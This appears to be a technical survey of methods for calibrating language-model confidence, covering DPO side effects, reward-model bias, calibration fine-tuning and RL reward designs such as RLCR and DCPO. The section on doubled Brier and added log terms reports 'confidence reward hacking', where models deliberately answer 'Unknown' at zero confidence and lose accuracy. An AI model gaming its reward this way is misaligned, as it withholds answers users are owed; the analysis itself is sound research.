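The lost probability has to go somewhere. Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs:

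| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space, "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The first case is harmless. In the other two, the preferred and rejected words mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors a model uses to turn its internal state into logits. Suppose "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.2, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1), where the first number stands for negation. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (−0.2, 2). The negation they share mostly cancels in the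 subtraction, so one step raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.2 but that of "No" by only 1.8.

This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO on pairs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses to try to make it refuse harmful requests more often. In over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They then measured how similar the two responses in each pair were in the model's internal representations, and trained on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar. This raised the refusal rate more than adding ordinary cross-entropy on the preferred response did. But the filter discards most of the data, and it stopped working when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs.

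Other repairs change the loss. *SLIME* (2026) adds cross-entropy on the preferred text and penalizes the model when tokens in the rejected text become too improbable. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected text's term by a gate

$$g = \sigma\bigl(50\,(s - 0.1)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. At $s = 0.2$ the gate is 0.99, which leaves DPO almost unchanged. At $s = 0.02$ it is 0.02, so training nearly stops pushing down a text that is already improbable. They tested this on a small model, Pythia-410M. The table gives changes in log-probability:

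| | Gap | Preferred texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO (aims for a fixed gap) | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO (aims for fixed rewards) | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Under ordinary DPO, the log-probability of the model's top choice rose by 5.9 while that of almost every other choice fell. This is how one would expect overconfidence to develop. The earlier method Cal-DPO fixed most of the problem without a gate. These measurements don't include accuracy, so they can't show whether any of the repairs improves calibration.

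### Correcting the reward model

One source of overconfidence after preference training is that reward models tend to score confident responses higher. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores for copies of the same response with a high or a low confidence rating attached. The copies with the high rating tended to score higher, even when people had rejected the response.

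They tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model on such copies, with $h$ for high confidence and $l$ for low:

$$L = -\log\sigma\bigl(R(y^+, h) - R(y^+, l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y^-, l) - R(y^-, h)\bigr)$$

The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare response as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

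Here $c$ is the stated confidence. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward for a response that scores 1 above average and subtracts 0.8 for one that scores 1 below. Neither repair requires known correct answers, only the preference data or the reward model.

The results for Llama3-8B, answering without reasoning first, are:

| | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, retrained model | ECE, adjusted reward | AUROC, all three |
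|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.58 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.65, 0.61, 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 | 0.54, 0.58, 0.49 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 | 0.50, 0.57, 0.53 |

ECE fell every time, but AUROC stayed close to chance, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence rather than to recognize their mistakes. On GSM8K, even the best version was right about 10% of the time with an average confidence of around 90%. The adjusted reward is also flawed because it is linear in $c$, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1. The absolute difference is a bad score for the same reason.

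### Fine-tuning after preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame *preference collapse*. A model trained on preferences favours one response far more strongly than people do, and they argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where it puts nearly all its probability on one option. Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, is ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The table gives ECE on new questions from the same datasets, then on a different dataset:

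| | Preference-trained | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.190, 0.101 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.122, 0.082 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.101, 0.050 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.187, 0.112 | 0.065, 0.042 |

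Fine-tuning had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions, and it slightly improved accuracy without harming the models' general responses. On the different dataset, temperature scaling had lower error for Vicuna and nearly the same error for Llama. Temperature scaling also had lower error on familiar questions for all four models when Xiao and colleagues measured the calibration of every option, not just the chosen one.

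A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a calibration penalty. It raised Llama's accuracy from 62% to 83%, a surprisingly large gain from 3,000 questions, and its ECE was 0.090. Xiao and colleagues argue that above some level of accuracy, a model can't be perfectly calibrated without giving up correct answers. That can't be right if, as they assume, a model can represent any probabilities, because any such model could keep its answers and still reach a confidence ECE of zero in the way Model A did.

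Xie, Liu and Yao applied a similar remedy to Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on seven tasks. For the open-ended tasks they used the model's own correct answers as training text, and they also trained it to judge whether an answer was right. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Adjusting the temperature could have produced the drop in ECE but hardly the rise in AUROC. Training on the same data with DPO or GRPO made confidence less reliable. The tests covered the same seven tasks as the training, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

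Some newer methods act during preference training. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs and reports a lower ECE and Brier score than ordinary DPO. But it computes both from the confidence of verifiers and judges, so they may be weak evidence about the model's own confidence.

### Better-ranked text can still be false

Sequence likelihood calibration and DPO both compare responses to the same prompt. One pair might be used to train a model to rank "Paris" above "Lyon" as the capital of France, and another to rank a polite guess at an obscure birthday above a rude one. Neither pair trains the model to treat its answer about Paris as more likely to be true than its answer about the birthday. AUROC measures how well a model ranks answers to different questions, so a model can rank every training pair correctly and still be unable to pick out its own errors.

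The preferred response in a training pair may be false. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) labels each response as factual or not and uses the labels to correct pairs in which a false response is preferred to a factual one. This should make false text less likely, but it doesn't teach the model how confident to be.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds preference pairs in which both responses make the same claims, but the preferred one expresses less confidence in the false claims and more in the true ones. Because the claims are identical, DPO can widen the gap between the responses' probabilities only by changing the confidence. A person or program still has to check whether each claim is true first.

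## How can a language model be rewarded for knowing when it may be wrong?

RLVR rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Teaching a model which of its answers are doubtful requires a reward that depends on more than correctness, such as a stated confidence or a decision to abstain. The main confidence-based and abstention-based designs are closely related, and small mistakes in either can train a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

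### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (c - o)^2$$

This is the RLVR reward minus the Brier score. At confidence $c$, a right answer earns $1 - (1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

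If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Confidence appears only in the last term, so the best confidence is $c = p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance of success, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating a confidence of 1 gives only 0.20.

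These two incentives could conflict, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under RLCR this earns 0, which is less than $p^2$ for any answer with some chance of being right. RLCR avoids the conflict because its reward for correctness is at least as large as any amount by which the model could improve its confidence score by being wrong. That improvement is at most 1 with the Brier score but has no limit with log loss. No fixed reward for correctness is therefore large enough for log loss, so Damani and colleagues restrict their general result to bounded scores.

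A "60% chance" of being right describes what a model can judge with limited information and computation, since the answer itself either matches the correct one or doesn't. To give the model uncertainty to judge, Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of them. For mathematics, they also tried first fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

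*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several answers. The model might list tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. It earns a point for each right answer and loses the average Brier score of the three confidences. This suits questions with several acceptable answers, but the first answer can be less accurate. On a set of medical diagnoses, a model trained to give three answers got its first one right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

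### Penalties that make guessing a bad bet

The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues want tests to state amounts to a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$. The average reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75:

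| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward if 60% sure | Average reward if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, this is the ordinary RLVR reward, which encourages guessing. Higher thresholds suit users for whom a mistake would have serious consequences. Ideally, one model would handle all thresholds, answering freely when the prompt sets a low one and abstaining often when it sets a high one.

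In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train such a model. For each training problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, put the scoring rule in the prompt and rewarded the model by that rule. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a hard contest for school students.

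Training didn't teach the model to follow the confidence threshold in the prompt, and it abstained about as often whatever the threshold was. At a threshold of 0, where abstaining has no benefit, it still abstained so much that it was often less accurate than a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. At a threshold of 1, where it should answer only if certain, it still gave wrong answers. Training reduced the number of wrong answers, but the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as the threshold rose.

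Wu and colleagues blame noisy training, since the model must learn a different policy for every threshold from a single random draw per problem. The size of the penalties may have made this worse. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 99 points at 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would shrink the largest penalties, but Bereket and Leskovec showed that it can also distort incentives. The test was preliminary, with one small model and results for only the first 60 training steps, so a longer or better-designed run might succeed.

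### Averaging the thresholds gives RLCR

Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence $c$, and a rule then withholds the answer if $c$ is below the user's threshold. The user can change the threshold without retraining the model.

Training uses rewards rescaled to stay between −1 and 1. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and an abstention earns $2t-1$, where $t$ is the confidence threshold for answering. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, so it still beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is above $t$.

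They then average this reward over all thresholds, each counted equally. A model with confidence $c$ answers at every threshold below $c$ and abstains at every threshold above it, so a right answer earns

$$\int_0^c 1\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = c + (c - c^2) = 1-(1-c)^2$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$\int_0^c (-1)\,dt + \int_c^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -c + (c - c^2) = -c^2$$

These are the RLCR rewards, so training with RLCR is the same as training a model to decide well for a user whose threshold could be anything from 0 to 1. It also avoids the noise of the failed experiment, because every answer counts towards every threshold.

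Without the rescaling, averaging the rule gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence $c$ approaches 1, so the unscaled rule discourages overconfidence much more strongly than RLCR does.

Wu and colleagues tried two other sources of confidence. One was the *critic*, a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward. Because its training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual reward, its prediction for a finished answer should approach the probability that the answer is right. The critic was a strong baseline, and using it doesn't require the model to state its confidence. They also trained models to rate each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. The software can then highlight doubtful steps instead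 of hiding the whole solution.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a log score with no separate reward for correctness. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by ten to give $c$. The reward is $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Clipping $c$ to stay slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 keeps the penalty finite.

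Suppose a logarithmic score limits probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, and an answer has an 80% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 8 out of 10 then earns an average reward of −0.50, compared with −0.54 for 9 and −0.93 for 10. The model should say 10 only if it is at least 96% sure. Under the Brier score, that cutoff would be 95%, so the two scores differ less on a coarse scale than one might expect from their formulas.

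The log score on its own would be a poor reward for choosing answers, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores the same as a right one with a confidence of 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by generating in two steps. The model first writes an answer, which training treats as fixed, and then writes a confidence, which is the only text that training rewards. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Training adjusts weights that the model also uses to write answers, so answers could still change as a side effect, but the reward doesn't favor worse answers. This stage can't improve the answers either, so the method suits a model that has already learned its task.

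### When a wrong answer earns more

Anyone who trains answers and confidence together has to choose how much each counts. A developer who cares a lot about calibration might double the Brier term in RLCR, which seems harmless. The expected reward for an honest attempt is then

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$$

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Brier term doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 |
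| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 |

A wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0 in both columns. With the doubled term, that is better than the expected reward for an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this *confidence reward hacking* in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Adding a log score instead of a Brier score to the correctness reward is worse, because an honest attempt then needs about a 65% chance of success for its expected reward to exceed 0.

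Experiments tested whether models actually exploit this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training with four rewards. HotpotQA-Modified removes two source paragraphs at random from each question, which makes some questions very hard to answer. BigMath and DeepMath-103K are math datasets.

| | Right or wrong | RLCR | Brier term doubled | Log score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
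| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath-103K, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. In some cases it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, although the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards could answer many of the same questions.

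The theory is less reliable at predicting on which datasets the model will give up entirely. On DeepMath-103K, it gave up on every question, including easy ones that it could have learned to answer correctly more than half the time. Perhaps its accuracy was below 50% on most questions early in training, when giving up was the better policy, and it then never got the practice it needed to improve. On hard BigMath questions, doubling the term did almost no harm, although average accuracy was only 32%. That average may combine problems that the model nearly always solves with others that it never solves, in which case giving up would gain it little.

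When Tan and colleagues removed the correctness reward and trained on the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this failure by keeping the answers fixed.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are free of this problem. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one, both of them smooth functions. The model has no incentive to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly if and only if:

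1. $f'(c)/(c-1)$ equals $g'(c)/c$ at every confidence between 0 and 1.
2. That shared value is never positive.
3. As confidence approaches 0, the reward for a right answer is at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

The first condition comes from setting the slope of the expected reward to zero at $c = p$. The second ensures that $c = p is a maximum rather than a minimum by requiring that, as confidence rises, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises. If the shared value is always strictly negative, the true probability is the only confidence that maximizes the expected reward. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward meets the three conditions but not this stricter version, because its shared value is zero everywhere and every confidence earns the same reward.

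The third condition prevents deliberate mistakes. When confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $pf(p) + (1-p)g(p)$, and its slope is $f(p) - g(p)$. This difference between the two rewards never decreases as confidence rises, so if it is at least zero at zero confidence, it stays that way at every higher confidence.

RLCR passes because the shared value is −2 and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier term is doubled, the reward at zero confidence falls to −1 for a right answer but stays at 0 for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a right answer earns −0.62 and a wrong one earns −0.02, so training discourages right answers. Wrong answers earn more than right ones at any stated confidence below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence, but giving up completely still earns more than an honest attempt.

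The log score can also be used without encouraging the model to give up. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19 and used a scale on which the lowest possible confidence was about 0.005. With these settings, the model could not state a confidence low enough to make giving up worthwhile, and its accuracy was about the same as with the right-or-wrong reward.

Some developers may want a model to abstain when it is unsure, for instance to avoid spreading falsehoods. Tan and colleagues show how to build a reward for this by subtracting suitable constants from $f$ and $g$, which makes the reward safe only above a chosen confidence. With the Brier score, however, abstaining still yields a higher reward up to twice the chosen confidence, so a developer who wants the model to attempt any question on which its confidence exceeds 30% would have to choose 15%.

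### Choosing which way to err

Safe rewards all have their maximum at the true probability, but they differ in how much they penalize a miss. The table shows the expected loss from misstating the confidence of an answer that has a 70% chance of being right:

| | Stated confidence of 0.9 | Stated confidence of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
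| Brier–log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Averaging the unscaled threshold rule gives the Brier–log hybrid, which here penalizes overconfidence almost three times as heavily as underconfidence. Overconfidence-4 penalizes underconfidence more heavily, but the imbalance is smaller. Tan and colleagues order these rewards from right-or-wrong at the overconfident end, through RLCR in the middle, to the hybrid at the underconfident end. Two adjustable families, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, fill the space on either side of RLCR.

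The rewards differ in how they weight thresholds when averaging the rescaled rule. RLCR weights all thresholds equally. The overconfident rewards give more weight to low thresholds, as if most users didn't mind mistakes, and the underconfident ones weight high thresholds more.

A perfectly calibrated model would state the same confidence under every reward in the table except the first. The differences matter because real models are not perfectly calibrated. In experiments with three small models, average confidence generally moved in the predicted direction along the range. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses broke the required format and so counted as wrong. On BigMath, RLCR and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models, so the choice between them may matter mainly on harder tasks.

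### Does rewarding calibration cost accuracy?

In theory RLCR rewards the best available answer, so calibration should cost nothing. Ma and colleagues argue that there is a fundamental conflict. They trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary RLVR and with RLCR, and asked both versions to state a confidence:

| | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
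| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

RLCR did better on the three easier tests and worse on the two hardest. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a seven-point drop is about two problems. RLCR was also less accurate on three programming tests, most clearly on the harder two. Over the five mathematics tests, the RLVR model averaged 57.4%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and its average rose to 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence.

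Ma and colleagues explain the loss with a theorem about gradients. Suppose a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then also makes confident responses more likely, which raises the model's average confidence when it is already too high. The update that improves accuracy therefore conflicts with the one that improves calibration.

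The proof is weak because it compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, even though the update also raises accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Its overall confidence is 0.89, 49 points too high. If training raises accuracy to 50% and changes nothing else, overall confidence rises to 0.90 and the excess shrinks to 40 points. Accuracy always rises at least as fast as confidence in this setting, because the confidence of right and wrong responses can't differ by more than 1. Improving accuracy therefore reduces the overconfidence, and the theorem doesn't establish a conflict for rewards like RLCR's.

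A better explanation may be that RLCR gives the model little reason to improve on hard questions. A right answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one with the same confidence. At a confidence of 0.05 the difference is only 0.1, while RLVR always gives 1. The experiments by Tan and colleagues offer some support, since accuracy on DeepMath-103K falls along with this difference:

| | Extra reward for being right at 0.05 confidence | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
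|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 53.1% | 41.9% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.18 | 53.2% | 41.7% |
| RLCR | 0.10 | 51.1% | 39.8% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.07 | 49.5% | 39.1% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.05 | 33.1% | 29.2% |

All five rewards meet the three conditions for safety, so a model can lose accuracy even when its reward gives it no incentive to answer wrongly. The hybrid reduced accuracy at least as much on easy questions as on hard ones, which doesn't fit this explanation unless the model had low confidence in both early in training. On the other three datasets, the hybrid reduced accuracy only slightly.

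Another possible cause is that RLCR gives one reward to the whole response. Suppose two responses contain equally good reasoning and reach the right answer, but one states a confidence of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.51, so training favours the whole first response, including its reasoning, over the second.

Ma and colleagues fix this with a method called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). The reasoning and answer receive the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, while the confidence receives its own:

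$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\bigl|\,c - [\lambda \bar o + (1-\lambda)\,o\,]\,\bigr|$$

Here $\bar o$ is the share of correct answers among the model's eight responses to the same question during training. Each part of the reward affects only its own tokens. On the five mathematics tests, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This result is much better evidence for separating the two rewards than the theorem is.

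However, the confidence reward uses an absolute difference, which isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. If six of eight responses are right and $\lambda = 0.5$, the targets are 0.875 for right responses and 0.375 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always stating 0.875, although it is right only 75% of the time. Using the group's accuracy alone ($\lambda = 1$) would remove this problem, since the target would be 0.75 for every response, but in the experiments it raised ECE to 0.209. Rewarding the model partly on whether each response is right seems to teach it enough about its mistakes to outweigh the flaw.

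The loss of accuracy from RLCR is not inevitable. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.3% on AIME 2024 with RLCR and 47.9% with right-or-wrong rewards. But they also found that changing the weight of the Brier term traded accuracy against calibration, and no weight clearly improved both.

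### Confidence during the reasoning

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), doesn't reward the model for matching its confidence to the outcome. It cuts a chain of reasoning at several points and has the model answer immediately from each one, several times. If at least half of these answers are right, the point counts as promising. Meanwhile a *probe*, a small network that reads the model's internal state, estimates the chance of success at each point. The model's reward is 1 or −1 for its final answer, plus a multiple of

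$$\text{average confidence at promising points} - \text{average confidence at the other points}$$

With confidences of 0.7 and 0.8 at two promising points and 0.4 at one unpromising point, the margin is 0.35. A wider margin always earns more reward, so this reward alone would push confidence towards 0 and 1. Training the probe separately with cross-entropy prevents this by keeping its estimates tied to actual success rates. The margin reward only trains the model to reason in a way that lets the probe tell promising points from unpromising ones. The method therefore targets separation more directly than RLCR does, but it produces a probe's estimate rather than a confidence that users can read in the answer.

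Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state one confidence in its answer, $c_a$, and another in its reasoning, $c_r$. They subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The aim is to allow high confidence in an answer only when the model also trusts the reasoning behind it. Lee and Lee don't check the reasoning itself, so a model that happens to reach a correct answer through bad reasoning is still rewarded for high confidence in both the answer and the reasoning.

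The penalty also makes the best stated confidence too low. If both weights equal $\lambda$, the expected reward is highest at

$$c_a = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda\,p(1-p)}$$

For an answer with an 80% chance of being right and a weight of 0.5, this is 0.74. RL-ARC is therefore biased towards underconfidence, much as label smoothing is. This bias could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, even if the second confidence added no information. It doesn't encourage wrong answers, because the expected reward still rises with $p$.

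*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method called RLMF to train a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence. The paper estimates internal confidence from how consistently the model answers when sampled repeatedly. If a model gives the same false answer nine times out of ten, a stated confidence of 90% counts as faithful. A faithful model can therefore be confidently wrong, although the full reward also includes terms for correctness and ordinary calibration.

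The model states a confidence for each sentence of its response, and a separate prompt asks it to predict what share of those confidences are faithful. If the prediction is $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the measured share is $F$, then

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F)^2$$

When a response is more faithful than average for its group, training multiplies that part of its advantage by $1 + Z$, where $Z$ is larger the more accurately the model predicted its own faithfulness. For example, if 80% of the confidences are faithful and the model predicted 80%, the multiplier is 2. If it predicted 50%, the multiplier is 1.91, and if it predicted 0%, it is 1.36. Moderate errors in self-judgement therefore make little difference to the reward. The multiplier applies to the response and not to the prediction, so if the model gets better at judging itself, that is a side effect.

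After training, a second language model rewrites the numbers as phrases such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". Developers can change the style of these hedges for different readers without repeating the reinforcement learning.

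## For language models, does training for calibration beat a correction added afterwards?

RLCR changes the reward, so a developer has to run the reinforcement learning again to use it. A developer with a model already trained with RLVR can instead keep that model unchanged and train a separate predictor to estimate which of its answers are right. The predictor can read the question and the model's reasoning, so it can use far more information than a temperature fitted to the output probabilities. On questions like those used in training, the best separate predictors have done about as well as RLCR. RLCR has done better on unfamiliar questions, although its calibration there is still poor.

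### RLCR against a separate classifier

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with several ways of estimating confidence in an RLVR model's answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with each reward and also tested the resulting models on six unfamiliar sets of questions. For the RLVR model, they fine-tuned two confidence classifiers, one with cross-entropy and one with the Brier score. Each classifier is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B that reads the question and the full response and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They also tried the average probability of the answer's tokens and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the RLVR model's final layer.

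| | HotpotQA: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Six other sets: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, cross-entropy classifier | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
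| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR had the lowest ECE in both tests, with little or no loss of accuracy. It answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for RLVR, and 56.2% of the questions in the other test, compared with 53.9% for RLVR. The classifiers' ECE was fairly close to RLCR's on HotpotQA, but they require training and running a second large model.

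The ECE figures are less impressive than they look, because a constant confidence scores almost as well on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a developer labels enough HotpotQA answers to learn that the RLVR model is right 63% of the time, then assigns 63% confidence to every answer it gives on any dataset. On HotpotQA, this gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.23. On the other six sets, the published accuracies imply an average ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.26. The cross-entropy classifier does no better on unfamiliar questions, even though it takes every question and response as input. RLCR's ECE is only slightly lower, at 0.21, but its Brier score is clearly lower because its confidence partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

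### Would rescaling the baselines close the gap?

Damani and colleagues didn't fit a temperature or a Platt correction to any of the baselines. This omission matters most for the answer probability, which had a very poor ECE on HotpotQA but a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR (0.72 against 0.69). A correction that preserves the order of the scores would keep that AUROC and remove most of the ECE. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best such correction would give the answer probability a Brier score of about 0.20. The same calculation for RLCR gives 0.21, which matches its measured score. A simple rescaling might therefore have matched RLCR on HotpotQA.

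But the HotpotQA test is not a close match for the training questions, most of which lacked a paragraph needed to answer them. The test questions lacked none. On held-out questions with paragraphs missing, the AUROCs look very different:

| | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
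| Cross-entropy classifier | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Brier classifier | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

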